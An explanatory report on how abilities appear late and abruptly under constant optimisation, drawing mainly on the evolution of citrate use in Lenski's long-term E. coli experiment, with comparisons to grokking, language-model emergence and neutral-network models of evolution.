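# Sudden emergence of capabilities under sustained optimisation in a fixed training environment

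## What does it mean for an ability to appear late and suddenly in a fixed environment?

An ability appears late and suddenly in a fixed environment when a population of organisms, or a neural network in training, goes through a very long stretch of optimisation without getting noticeably better at a task, then becomes good at it within a short time, although nobody has changed the conditions. For example, in an experiment that has run since 1988, one of twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* began to feed on citrate, which had been in its flasks from the first day. Machine-learning researchers have seen a similar effect, which they call grokking, in networks that quickly began to answer unseen examples correctly long after they had learned their training examples. Whether a long period without visible progress means that no more will come depends on what was happening during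 that period.

### Selection and gradient descent

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this success. When all three hold, the population changes. The conditions can also apply to things other than animals and plants. One of Lewontin's examples is RNA that an enzyme copies in a test tube, where the variants that are copied faster come to predominate.

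Fitness here means an organism's reproductive success relative to a competitor in a given environment. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski, the biologist who founded the experiment, describes how his laboratory measures it. Evolved bacteria and their ancestor compete in one flask, and relative fitness is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of the ancestor.

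Training works on a single network. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which start at random values. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For every weight one can calculate how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone grew slightly, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. A training step then moves each weight a little way downhill:

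new weight = old weight − α × slope

where α, the learning rate, sets the length of the move. Programmers choose this procedure and the data. They do not write in the abilities that result, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers learn what a language model can do only by testing it afterwards.

Mutation does not follow a gradient towards higher fitness. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed, in a close relative of the strain Lenski later used, that mutations to virus resistance happen before the bacteria meet the virus, and so before resistance is useful. They compared the number of resistant cells in many separate cultures. If contact with the virus caused the mutations, the numbers would be about the same, apart from sampling error. Instead they varied widely, as expected if mutations happen at random during earlier growth, because an early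 mutant leaves more descendants than a late one. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* reports the same wide variation in another bacterium.

Individual mutations are random, but selection moves a population in the direction that raises fitness, much as gradient descent follows the slope of a loss. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change that selection makes in the average trait as a product, M × f, where f is the slope of fitness against the trait across the individuals present and M is the amount of variation among them. Gradient descent has the same form, but its slope is calculated at one point rather than estimated from a population. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, added a small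 random number to every weight of a single network and kept the change with a probability that falls as the loss rises. They proved that, averaged over many repetitions, the network follows the gradient even though nobody has calculated it. Simulations with finite mutations agreed with the proof, but it is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero, and a bacterial mutation that deletes a gene is not small in this sense.

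The contrast between gradient descent and natural selection is narrower than it looks, but two differences remain. Gradient descent uses the slope in every direction at once, while selection can act only along directions in which some individuals already differ. The two also behave differently where the fitness or loss landscape is perfectly flat. The geneticist Sewall Wright held that selection stops indefinitely once a population reaches such a stretch, and *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) presents this as one of his reasons for giving random drift so large a role. Mutations still arise there, but in gradient descent the gradient is zero, so the weights stay where they are unless noise in training moves them.

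People don't usually observe level ground in this strict sense. A plateau is a stretch of optimisation in which measured performance *on the ability in question* hardly changes, though much else may change. Lenski's bacteria grew steadily fitter on glucose through all the generations before any of them could use citrate.

### Late, abrupt, unexpected

Reports of sudden emergence tend to conflate three claims, two of which are that an ability appeared late and that it appeared abruptly. If a network trains for 1,000 steps and its score on some test stays at 2% until step 900, reaches 95% by step 910 and remains there, the ability appeared both late and abruptly. If the same jump happened between steps 50 and 60, it would be just as abrupt, but early. If the score instead began rising from 2% at step 600 and climbed evenly to 95% at step 1,000, the ability would appear late but gradually.

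Surprise depends on what observers expect, so an ability can appear late and suddenly without surprising anyone. Researchers often repeat a run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If twenty earlier runs all jumped between steps 890 and 930, researchers could predict roughly when the twenty-first would jump, but that jump would still be late and sudden. A score that rises steadily from the first step can also surprise people who thought the network was too small for the task.

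Abruptness also depends on how the ability is measured. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the simplest case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with training time or size, but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1. A milder version occurs whenever an answer counts only if all of it is right. A network that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 90% per digit it succeeds in 35% of tries, and at 99% it succeeds in 90%.

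How precisely a jump can be timed also depends on the spacing of the measurements. A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training, and a jump between neighbouring checkpoints could have taken any time up to the gap between them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with 154 checkpoints per run, most of them 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps. On a task of continuing a sequence that had already occurred in the prompt, the probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Probability is a graded measure, so the jump was not produced by an all-or-nothing test. It took no longer than the gap between the two checkpoints, which is less than 1% of the run. Lenski's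 laboratory similarly stores living samples of each of its bacterial populations, freezing them nowadays every 500 generations, and can revive them.

### Growth over time and differences in size

In writing about language models, "emergence" mostly refers to abilities that appear in larger models, rather than suddenly during one model's training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) made the word popular for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with performance close to guessing up to some critical size and well above guessing beyond it. Graphs of this pattern compare different networks, each usually at the end of its training, so they can show a jump even if no single network improved suddenly.

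A much-cited example is the addition of three-digit numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the accuracy as 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. These results do not show how sharp the rise is, because the figures include nothing between the last two models, which differ in size by a factor of thirteen. The apparent jump may also come from the scoring. CSET reports that Stanford researchers found a smooth improvement with size when they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this objection alongside the original claim. CSET reasonably replies that a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that cannot, so all-or-nothing scoring may be what matters in practice.

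Another weakness of graphs over size is that they usually rest on one training run per size, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) observes, and runs that differ only in their seed can end with or without the ability. Baherwani and colleagues followed ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Some of the small models never learned the repetition task. At each of the two largest sizes all ten did, at steps that varied from seed to seed but came earlier on average in larger models. This suggests how a jump over time can turn into a jump over size. If small networks would need more training than they get to acquire the ability, and large ones would not, a comparison of finished models shows failure below some size and success above it. This report is concerned with the time course within one run or one population, and with size only where it affects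 when the ability appears.

### What stays fixed

An environment is fixed if the experimenter does not change its rules, such as the source of the data, the objective, the reward or the growth conditions. The learner or population may still change what it encounters under those rules.

Lenski's experiment keeps the environment about as constant as biology allows. Each day, researchers transfer 0.1 millilitres of every culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium of known composition. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, then run out of glucose and stop growing until the next transfer. Lenski kept the glucose concentration low so that waste products would not build up. A strain that lives partly on the waste of others does better when it is rare than when it is common, so its fitness depends on the other bacteria present. The precaution worked only in part.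 Some and perhaps most of the populations have shown such dependence for part of their history, though Lenski judges the effects small compared with the total gain in fitness.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its own actions, and those actions affect which situations it meets, whereas a network trained on stored examples cannot change them. The rules of a computer game may stay the same throughout training, but a player that has learned to survive the first room begins to see the second. Zhao describes a similar loop for language models in interactive use, whose data depend partly on their own behaviour. In such a setting, an ability may appear late and suddenly simply because the learner has only just reached the situations in which it is rewarded.

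### Changes that do not pay at the time

A neutral change is a change in genome or weights that does not affect fitness or loss when it occurs. Lenski built one into his experiment. Half of the populations descend from a mutant that can grow on the sugar arabinose, and the other half from a parent that cannot. Before the experiment began, he let the two compete in the glucose medium and found them equally fit. On a plate where arabinose is the only food, only the mutant grows. Whether a change is neutral therefore depends on the environment and, as discussed below, on which other changes are present.

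A mutation can behave as neutral even if it slightly changes fitness. Chance affects who leaves offspring, and in a small population it can outweigh a slight advantage. Geneticists measure a mutation's advantage or disadvantage by its selection coefficient, s, where s = 0.0001 means an advantage of 0.01%. They express the strength of chance through the effective population size, Nₑ, which is typically well below the actual number of individuals. *Molecular Population Genetics* treats a mutation as nearly neutral, with chance dominating selection, when Nₑ times the absolute value of s is less than 1. A mutation with s = 0.0001 is nearly neutral if Nₑ is 1,000, since the product is 0.1, but clearly under selection if Nₑ is a million. Comparisons between species fit the rule less neatly. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* looked for the expected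 larger share of effectively neutral variants in species with small Nₑ, and found it only after accounting for whether a species reproduces sexually.

Other changes are useful immediately, for a reason unrelated to the later ability. A mutation may spread because it shortens the pause before growth begins, and also happen to make it possible for some new trait to evolve later. Selection carries this mutation through the population, whereas a neutral mutation spreads by chance or by sharing a genome with a useful one. In hindsight, it is easy to mistake the first kind for the second, because neither visibly affected the new trait when it arose.

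The usual explanation for how a mutation with no immediate effect can matter later is epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. For example, if mutations A and B each do nothing alone but together raise fitness by 10%, whichever comes first is neutral, but its presence makes the other beneficial.

In a network with two weights, u and v, a change that leaves the loss the same can make later improvement possible. Let the output be u × v, the desired output 1, and the loss ½(1 − uv)². When both weights are zero, the loss is ½ and its slope is zero for both weights, so gradient descent without noise stays there forever. If we set u to 0.5 by hand, the loss is still ½, but the slope for v becomes −0.5 and the next training step starts to reduce the loss.

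If both weights instead start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, the output rises slowly but stays below 0.05 for about 550 steps, then climbs to 0.95 in about 300 more. Each of those early steps lowers the loss by an amount too small to see on a graph. This is hidden progress, which is gradual internal change towards a solution that the headline measure does not yet show. It differs from neutral change, even where the two curves look the same.

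Two questions remain. The first is whether populations and networks under fixed rules gain abilities late and abruptly, after accounting for the choice of measure and the gaps between measurements. If they do, the second is whether earlier changes that were neutral when they happened make the jump more likely. Experimenters can test the second directly with frozen samples or checkpoints, by restarting many copies from an early state and many from a later one and counting how often each set gains the ability. A higher count from the later state shows that some change between the two states made the ability more likely. To show that the change was neutral, experimenters also have to measure its effect on fitness or loss when it first arose.

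## Did bacteria in a constant environment gain a new ability late, and what prepared it?

Researchers have run both of these tests on Lenski's bacteria. One of his twelve populations gained the ability to feed on citrate late, after about 31,500 generations in constant conditions. Strains frozen shortly before that point evolve the ability again more often than early ones do, so something in between made it more likely. But most of the mutations since linked to the change do not look neutral. Several helped the bacteria live on glucose and its by-products, and one of these probably made the ability to use citrate harder to gain for thousands of generations. Weaker competition also helped prepare the change.

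### An unused food supply

The flasks contain 139 micromoles of glucose per litre and 1,700 micromoles of citrate. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces this surplus to the 1940s, when the microbiologist Bernard Davis added citrate to his growth medium after finding that it made penicillin kill bacteria more effectively. Other laboratories later copied his recipe. *E. coli* uses citrate to take up iron but needs only about 10 micromoles per litre for this, and the citrate itself stays outside the cell.

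*E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists have long treated this inability as characteristic of the species. Blount knew of only one earlier report, from 1982, of a spontaneous mutant that could. The cell has all the enzymes it needs to break citrate down, but when oxygen is present it has no way to bring citrate in.

Over 30,000 generations, each population went through billions of mutations in a genome of only about 4.6 million DNA letters. Blount concludes that every ordinary one-step mutation had occurred many times in each population. If changing one letter had been enough for a large benefit, several populations should have gained it early.

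### The cloudy flask

On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper was transferring the cultures when he noticed that the flask holding population Ara−3 was much cloudier than the others. Every earlier case of such cloudiness had been contamination by other microbes, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted the population from its frozen sample of generation 33,000. The cloudiness returned in April and within days was about ten times that of the other flasks. The cells carried mutations in two genes that distinguish Ara−3 from the other eleven populations, so they could not be contaminants.

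The change was very fast. Blount reports that none of the colonies tested from the 8 April sample grew on citrate, whereas 70% to 97% of those from the following days did. Exponential growth can produce a change this fast. Suppose that efficient citrate users start as one cell in a thousand and multiply ten times as much as their neighbours each day. Their share is then 1% after one day, 9% after two, 50% after three and 91% after four. Someone watching only the cloudiness of the flask would see no change for a day or two and then a sudden increase.

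Some cells could use citrate well before the flask turned cloudy. Blount and his colleagues took frozen samples from generations 30,000 to 33,000 and tested 1,280 strains, each grown from a single cell, on a medium that reveals even weak use of citrate. They found no citrate users up to generation 31,000. About 0.5% of the population could use citrate at generation 31,500, and 15% and 19% could in the next two samples. These early users were so poor at it that they hardly grew for many hours after the glucose ran out. The flask therefore looked the same for about 1,500 generations, or about 225 daily transfers, after cells with the new trait had appeared. This was hidden progress in the sense of the previous section, but it covers only the last twentieth of the time before the flask turned cloudy.

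The new ability was nearly lost after it appeared. By generation 33,000, just before the takeover, the share of citrate users had fallen back to about 1.1%. Blount attributes the fall to clonal interference, which is competition between lineages that carry different beneficial mutations. Lenski's bacteria reproduce only by division and do not exchange genes, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells cannot come together in one descendant, and the weaker lineages disappear. It seems that some cells that could not use citrate had acquired a mutation that improved their growth on glucose, and that this helped them more than a weak ability to use citrate helped the others.

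### Two mutations that make a citrate user

The first of the mutations made the trait appear for the first time, in a weak form, a step known in this research as actualisation. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the bacterium switches it on only in the absence of oxygen, and Lenski's flasks are open to air. Whether a cell reads a gene depends largely on the promoter, a stretch of DNA in front of it. In Ara−3, a cell copied a piece of its chromosome that runs from the gene *rnk* to the gene *citG*, with *citT* in between, and placed the copy directly behind the original. One of the two copies of *citT* now lay behind the promoter of *rnk*, which is active in oxygen, so the cell began to make the same protein in the presence of oxygen.

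This gives only weak growth because the protein is an exchanger, which lets a citrate molecule in only by sending a smaller molecule out, usually succinate. Citrate has six carbon atoms and succinate has four, so with each exchange the cell gains two carbons but loses a molecule it needs for the next exchange.

Refinement, the later improvement of the trait, removed this limit. A mutation in the promoter of another gene, *dctA*, switched on a second transporter, which brings succinate back into the cell. The cell can then repeatedly exchange the same succinate for more citrate. Blount had attributed refinement to extra copies of the rearranged *citT* segment. Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory later identified the *dctA* mutation, and *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) ranks it as the most important refining change.

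Quandt and colleagues also report that strains rebuilt with only these two mutations can use all the citrate, so none of the dozens of other mutations Ara−3 had accumulated by then is strictly necessary for the ability. If the earlier history mattered, it must have affected how likely the two mutations were to occur, take effect or survive. Biologists call such an effect potentiation.

### Restarting from the freezer

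In 2008, Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published a test of two explanations. Citrate use may have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have come at any time, and Ara−3 happened to get it. Alternatively, earlier mutations may have made citrate use more likely to evolve, in which case later strains should evolve it more often than early ones. In three separate replay experiments, the researchers restarted evolution from strains that could not use citrate, taken from up to fourteen points between the ancestor and generation 32,500.

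| Replay experiment | Conditions | Restarts | Regained citrate use | Generation of the successful starting strains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Usual medium and daily transfer, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) |
| Second | Plates with citrate as the only food, for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 |
| Third | The same kind of plate with far more cells in total, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) |

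Across the three experiments, none of the 852 restarts from before generation 20,000 succeeded, compared with 17 of the 2,360 from generation 20,000 onwards. For each experiment, the researchers calculated the probability that chance alone would make the successful strains come from such late generations. It was 0.9% in the first, 0.07% in the second and 8% in the third, which was the largest experiment but gives the weakest support. For all three combined, the probability was below 0.01%.

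Late strains might also have regained the trait more often because they had a higher overall mutation rate. To check, the researchers measured how often the same strains underwent an unrelated mutation that restores growth on arabinose. The rate was within 1% of the ancestor's, so whatever had changed was specific to citrate.

Potentiation by earlier evolution therefore made a nearly impossible outcome more likely, but even the best-prepared strains seldom evolved the ability again. In the first experiment, the only one that kept the original feeding routine, 68 of 72 populations failed to evolve it, including most of those that started from a point within a thousand generations of the original event. The four that succeeded took between 750 and 3,700 generations.

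The replays do not show which mutations were responsible or how many there were. Blount used the family tree of the frozen strains to find that Ara−3 had split into at least three branches by generation 20,000, and that these coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. All three contained strains that could re-evolve citrate use, but strains from the branch where the trait first appeared did so most readily. This suggests at least two potentiating changes, one shared by all the branches and one found only in that branch.

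### What the first step was worth at different times

The replays succeeded too rarely to settle whether the preparing changes had been neutral. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested this more directly by making the actualising change in strains from many points in the history of Ara−3 and measuring its effect on fitness in each.

The natural duplication was too unstable to use, often collapsing back to a single copy, so Leon and colleagues inserted one copy of *citT*, with the *rnk* promoter in front of it, at a chromosomal site unrelated to glucose or citrate. A control version of each strain received only the antibiotic-resistance marker gene. The two versions then competed for three days in the usual medium. To check the insert, they compared it with the real duplication in the genetic background in which the trait had arisen.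 The insert raised fitness by 2.4% and the duplication by 2.2%, a difference well within measurement error.

Leon and colleagues expected switching on *citT* to be useless or harmful in the ancestor and to grow more valuable along the lineage, becoming useful just before generation 31,500. But it seemed to help even the ancestor, by about 1.0%, although this is close to the smallest difference that such competitions can detect and the evidence for any benefit is weak. More surprisingly, among 23 further strains from the middle of the history, the change lowered fitness in 11, by more than 20% in five of them. The researchers then grouped the strains that lie on or near the line of descent to the first citrate user.

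| Strains near the line of descent | Effect of switching on *citT* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and two early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

For about ten thousand generations, the population was becoming less suited to using citrate, or at least remained poorly suited to it. Leon and colleagues call this anti-potentiation. In two of the worst-affected strains, they found that the change greatly lengthened the pause before growth begins after each transfer. Grown alone, these cells eventually reached a higher density than their unaltered relatives because they had more to eat. In a shared flask, they started growing only after their relatives had taken the glucose. The most severe cases lie on side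 branches and probably arose separately, but the milder loss of 5.4% lies on what seems to be the main line.

A plateau like this does not fit slow, steady preparation. The confidence intervals of the earliest and latest groups overlap, and comparing the ancestor directly with the late strain gives only modest evidence that the benefit had grown. Much of the later mutations' effect was to repair damage caused by earlier ones.

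Leon and colleagues argue that clonal interference kept citrate use from evolving at the start, even though the first step was already slightly useful in the ancestor. Suppose that one cell acquires a mutation with a 1% fitness advantage and another acquires one with a 5% advantage. Relative to the unmutated cells, the first lineage doubles its numbers every 100 generations and the second every 20. After 500 generations the first has grown 32-fold and the second more than 33-million-fold. The 1% mutation would have spread if it had been alone, but the lineage with the 5% mutation displaces it first.

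Such stronger rivals were common early in the experiment because the bacteria were new to their environment, and many simple mutations improved their growth on glucose, often by disabling a gene. These mutations were also more common than the rearrangements that switch on *citT*. As the populations adapted, the large improvements ran out. Leon and colleagues used two models, fitted to the experiment's fitness and genome data, to estimate how much a typical successful mutation improved fitness at each stage. In both models, switching on *citT* was no more beneficial than a typical successful mutation at generation 5,000, but it was more beneficial by generation 29,000. By then, a lineage that carried it had a fair chance of lasting until the *dctA* mutation arrived.

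One measurement by Leon and colleagues makes this last step a little less secure. When they mixed the two versions of the late strain into the whole population from generation 31,000, at about 1% of the cells, the advantage of switching on *citT* was 0.9% instead of 2.4%. The difference is only marginally significant, and they reasonably conclude that the other bacteria in the flask did nothing to make citrate use more valuable. But the natural citrate users did arise as a rare type among many other bacteria, so if 0.9% is nearer the truth, their advantage over rival mutations was smaller than the group average suggests. A small advantage also fits their later fall from 19% to 1.1%.

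### Were the preparing mutations neutral?

Quandt and colleagues studied the strongest candidate for the mutation that prepared the bacteria to gain the new ability. It changes one DNA letter in *gltA*, the gene for citrate synthase. This enzyme makes citrate inside the cell, the first step of a central metabolic cycle. NADH, a product of that cycle, normally slows the enzyme, and the mutation removes most of this inhibition.

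Researchers tested whether the *gltA* mutation mattered by restoring the original version of the gene in the earliest known citrate user. The duplication of *citT* was neutral or slightly useful with the mutation, but without it caused a long delay before growth and a heavy loss in competition. So in this genetic background the first weak citrate users needed the *gltA* mutation to survive, a clear case of epistasis. The mutation was not sufficient, though, since one of the strains that Leon and colleagues found were most severely harmed by switching on *citT* carries the same *gltA* mutation, along with others of its own.

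When the *gltA* mutation arose, no cell in the population could use citrate, so the mutation cannot have spread by improving citrate use. Its benefit seems to have come from acetate. The medium is made without acetate, but *E. coli* releases it as waste while growing on glucose and feeds on it when the glucose is gone. Quandt and colleagues compared the mutated gene with the original in two strains from generation 25,000. In the usual medium, the mutation raised the fitness of one strain by about 3.5% and had no detectable effect in the other. When they added acetate, the mutation helped both strains.

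Two other mutations, in the genes *iclR* and *arcB*, belong to the same episode. Both genes encode proteins that limit the production of enzymes for using acetate, and the mutations in Ara−3 appear to remove this limit. When Quandt and colleagues put them into the ancestor, separately or together, the bacteria grew better on acetate. Leon and colleagues note that nearly all twelve populations have acquired mutations in both genes, which is hard to explain unless selection favoured them. The *arcB* and *gltA* mutations arose in the part of the family tree where switching on *citT* stopped being harmful. The *iclR* mutation alone seems not to have reduced that harm, but it may have helped to do so in combination with the others.

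Selection for growth on glucose may also have caused the earlier setback. A mutation in *nadR*, a gene that limits production of the molecule from which NADH is made, arose during the period when switching on *citT* first became harmful. All twelve populations have lost the gene's normal function, and deleting it from the ancestor raises fitness. Leon and colleagues present *nadR* only as a candidate, because other mutations arose in the same period and nobody had tested it separately. If they are right, selection first blocked the evolution of citrate use and later made it possible again, both times through mutations favoured for other reasons.

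The changes with the strongest evidence of preparing the jump were probably useful when they spread, so they are poor support for the idea that neutral changes prepared it.

The evidence does not rule out a contribution from neutral mutations. The final rise, from no clear effect to a benefit of 2.4%, happened between generations 27,000 and 29,000. The only mutation from that period in a known central metabolism gene lies near a group of genes for making certain amino acids. It is another candidate, but its own effect on fitness is unknown. In one of the two strains tested, the *gltA* mutation made no measurable difference in the usual medium.

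But "no measurable difference" is a much weaker claim than "neutral". These competitions struggle to detect effects below about 1%. One of Leon and colleagues' models uses a population of 33 million. By the rule given in the previous section, chance outweighs selection in a population that size only for effects smaller than about 3 in 100 million. The competitions would therefore miss a mutation with a 0.1% effect, even though selection on it would far outweigh chance. Showing that a change in such a large population was truly neutral would require far finer measurements than anybody has made here.

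The bacteria's evolution after the jump also counts against seeing the earlier changes as partial progress towards citrate use. The *gltA* mutation had helped weak citrate users to survive, but it became harmful once the bacteria had the *dctA* mutation and could live well on citrate. Several lineages then acquired second mutations in *gltA*. Those that Quandt and colleagues examined reduced the activity of citrate synthase, which undid the first mutation's effect and left the bacteria better off.

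The *gltA* mutation was not certain to survive, either. Quandt and colleagues detected it in the population's DNA at generation 25,000, but at generation 30,000 its frequency had fallen below their detection limit of somewhere between 1% and 5%. It reached nearly 100% by generation 33,500, as the citrate users, which carried it, spread through the population. If the small branch with the mutation had died out before then, Ara−3 might well still be living on glucose alone.

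### Citrate users within weeks

Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and van Hofwegen challenged the importance of this history in 2016 because they had obtained citrate users far more quickly. Minnich and Hovde repeat the argument in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). When citrate was the only source of carbon, mutants that could use it arose within 12 to 100 generations. When the researchers followed Lenski's procedure but transferred the cultures weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. The mutations were of the same type as in Ara−3, with extra copies of *citT* and a promoter from a neighbouring gene. Minnich and Hovde also moved the mutation into bacteria that had never been exposed to citrate, and it worked there too.

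Minnich and Hovde have a second explanation for the long delay. They say they worked with *E. coli* K-12, whereas Lenski uses a type B strain. K-12 switches on *dctA* when it senses succinate outside the cell. In type B, a small deletion has disabled the sensor, so these bacteria need an additional mutation before they can recover their succinate. Minnich and Hovde argue that if Lenski had chosen K-12, all twelve populations would probably have become citrate users quickly. They attribute the delay to a defective starting strain and a daily routine that favours citrate users for only part of each cycle, and they think no preparatory mutations are needed to explain it.

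Leon and colleagues reply that starving cells in a culture with only citrate creates a different selective environment from Lenski's flasks. In those flasks, the bacteria spend only about 16 to 18 hours of each day without growth before fresh glucose arrives. A cell that gains a little from citrate but is slow to resume growth on the glucose can lose more than it gained. In a culture with only citrate, cells without the citrate mutation cannot multiply at all, so a slow start hardly matters and there are no competing improvements in glucose use. Almost any cell that can use citrate will succeed there, whatever its other mutations.

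The two sides disagree less about biology than about the word "contingency". Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a report in *The Scientist*, called the debate "more about semantics than science". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that *E. coli* researchers use the word both for an unlikely event and for an event that depends on an earlier one. The work of Minnich and Hovde and the two-mutation strains of Quandt and colleagues both refute the claim that citrate use is impossible without a particular series of earlier mutations. But rapid success under other conditions does not refute the claim that earlier mutations changed the odds under Lenski's conditions.

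The defective sensor inherited from the type B ancestor can help explain why citrate use was slow to evolve in all twelve populations. But every strain in Blount's replays has that same defect, so it cannot explain why late strains of Ara−3 regained citrate use more often than early ones.

In Blount's second and third experiments, which used plates with citrate as the only food, late strains produced more citrate users than early ones, although the third experiment is inconclusive when taken alone. Early and late strains should have done equally well if citrate-only conditions made a strain's other mutations irrelevant. Competition for glucose cannot explain the difference, because the plates had no glucose. Blount suggested that an earlier mutation might have strengthened the effect of the later one, or made the DNA rearrangement itself possible. Leon and colleagues found that the same inserted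 piece of DNA led to somewhat more reading of *citT* in the late strain than in the ancestor, which might partly explain the difference. Their fitness measurements explain well why a weak citrate user could survive in the flasks when it did, but they explain less well why late strains produced more citrate users on the plates.

The weekly transfers may be the most instructive result in the dispute for understanding late jumps in general. The medium was the same and the bacteria needed the same kind of mutation, but a longer interval between feedings seems to have shortened the wait for the new ability from years to weeks. How long a plateau lasts depends on how strongly selection favours the first, weak version of an ability, as well as on what has happened before.

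### The other eleven populations

The other eleven populations have now had more than twice as long as Ara−3 needed. *80,000 Generations*, a report from the Barrick Lab, which now runs the experiment, records that researchers froze the 80,000-generation samples in August 2024 and that Ara−3 was still the only population to use citrate. Minnich and Hovde also knew of no second case in early 2025. The routine checks would catch a population that had become cloudy, but not a few weak citrate users among millions of other cells. Blount looked for such cells in all eleven populations, mostly at generation 41,500, and found no sign of the trait in more than 3,500 strains.

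Competition weakened in all twelve populations. Leon and colleagues expect that the benefits of rival mutations have long since become too small to keep citrate users down in the other eleven. If competition had been the only obstacle, some of these populations should have evolved citrate use by now, as Ara−3 did. A genetic obstacle is more likely. All eleven have lost the function of *nadR*, which may have made the first step towards citrate use harmful in each. Among the populations that kept a low mutation rate, only one besides Ara−3 had a lasting mutation in *gltA* by generation 50,000.

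Leon and colleagues think the other populations could still evolve citrate use if further mutations happen to adjust their metabolism in the right way. Up to generation 50,000, none of these populations had deleted *citT* or *dctA*, and in most of them both genes were unchanged. The cloudiness of the flasks can't distinguish a population that is a few mutations away from citrate use from one that will never get there. Researchers could tell them apart by switching on *citT* in frozen strains from each population and measuring the effect on fitness, as Leon and colleagues did for Ara−3.

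## How could neutral changes make a later jump more likely?

A neutral change can make a later jump more likely by leaving an organism one mutation away from an improvement that its relatives cannot reach in one step. The evidence for this from Lenski's bacteria is weak, but the theoretical support is stronger. In theory, a jump that needs two mutations comes about 35 times sooner in a population of 10,000 if the first mutation is neutral than if it lowers fitness by 5%. This speed-up depends heavily on population size, and drift can also move organisms away from an improvement.

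### Neutral networks

The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a landscape of peaks and valleys, where a population climbs to a local peak and stays there until a rare mutant crosses a valley of lower fitness to a higher peak. Another geneticist, Motoo Kimura, argued that most genetic variation does not affect fitness. *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) builds on Kimura's argument to describe a landscape of plateaus instead. A genome has so many possible single mutations that some usually leave fitness unchanged, and the same is true of the genomes they produce. A set of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations is called a neutral network, and a population can spread along it indefinitely without changing in fitness.

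Their main example is a simulation in which each genome is a string of 30 bits, divided into three blocks of ten. Fitness is the number of blocks made entirely of ones, so a partly correct block adds nothing. Of roughly a billion possible strings, one has fitness 3, 3,069 have fitness 2, about 3.14 million have fitness 1, and the rest have fitness 0. In every generation, the program draws 250 parents in proportion to their fitness, copies them, and flips each copied bit with probability 0.005.

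Fitness rises in steps even though these rules never change, a pattern Crutchfield and van Nimwegen call epochal evolution. In the run they show, the first complete block appeared around generation 20, a string with two complete blocks around generation 60, and the perfect string around generation 170. Average fitness stayed nearly level between these steps.

### What moves during a plateau

During a plateau, the share of the population at each fitness level stays about the same because mutations break completed blocks about as fast as selection replaces the damaged strings with copies of better ones. Meanwhile, the bits in unfinished blocks keep changing because selection doesn't act on them. Seeing these changes requires reading the genomes, since fitness alone shows no progress.

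Crutchfield and van Nimwegen use the word "portal" for a setting of these free bits that leads to a higher fitness level. A string with nine of a block's ten bits correct is no fitter than a string with none correct, but it is much closer to a portal. Each copy of it has a probability of about 0.005 of completing the block, compared with about 0.000025 when two bits are still wrong. The neutral mutation that corrected the ninth bit therefore made each copy about 200 times more likely to complete the block. This is potentiation, even though selection did not favour the mutation that caused it. It differs from hidden progress because nothing pushes the bits towards the portal, and the next mutation may well undo the last one.

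The steps arise because the population is finite. Strings at the next fitness level appear so rarely that the expected number per generation is far below one, so most generations contain none. Once one appears, selection multiplies it quickly. In a population large enough to contain every possible string from the start, average fitness would rise smoothly within a few generations, without plateaus, as the best strings took over.

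### Rare exits and valleys

On a graph of fitness, a population searching a neutral network looks the same as one stuck on Wright's peak. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) compare how long each takes to escape in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*. They call the obstacle on a neutral network an entropy barrier, because the population must search many equally fit genotypes to find a rare exit. A fitness barrier is a valley of less fit genotypes that the population must cross to reach the improvement. Escaping along a neutral path is generally orders of magnitude faster than crossing a valley.

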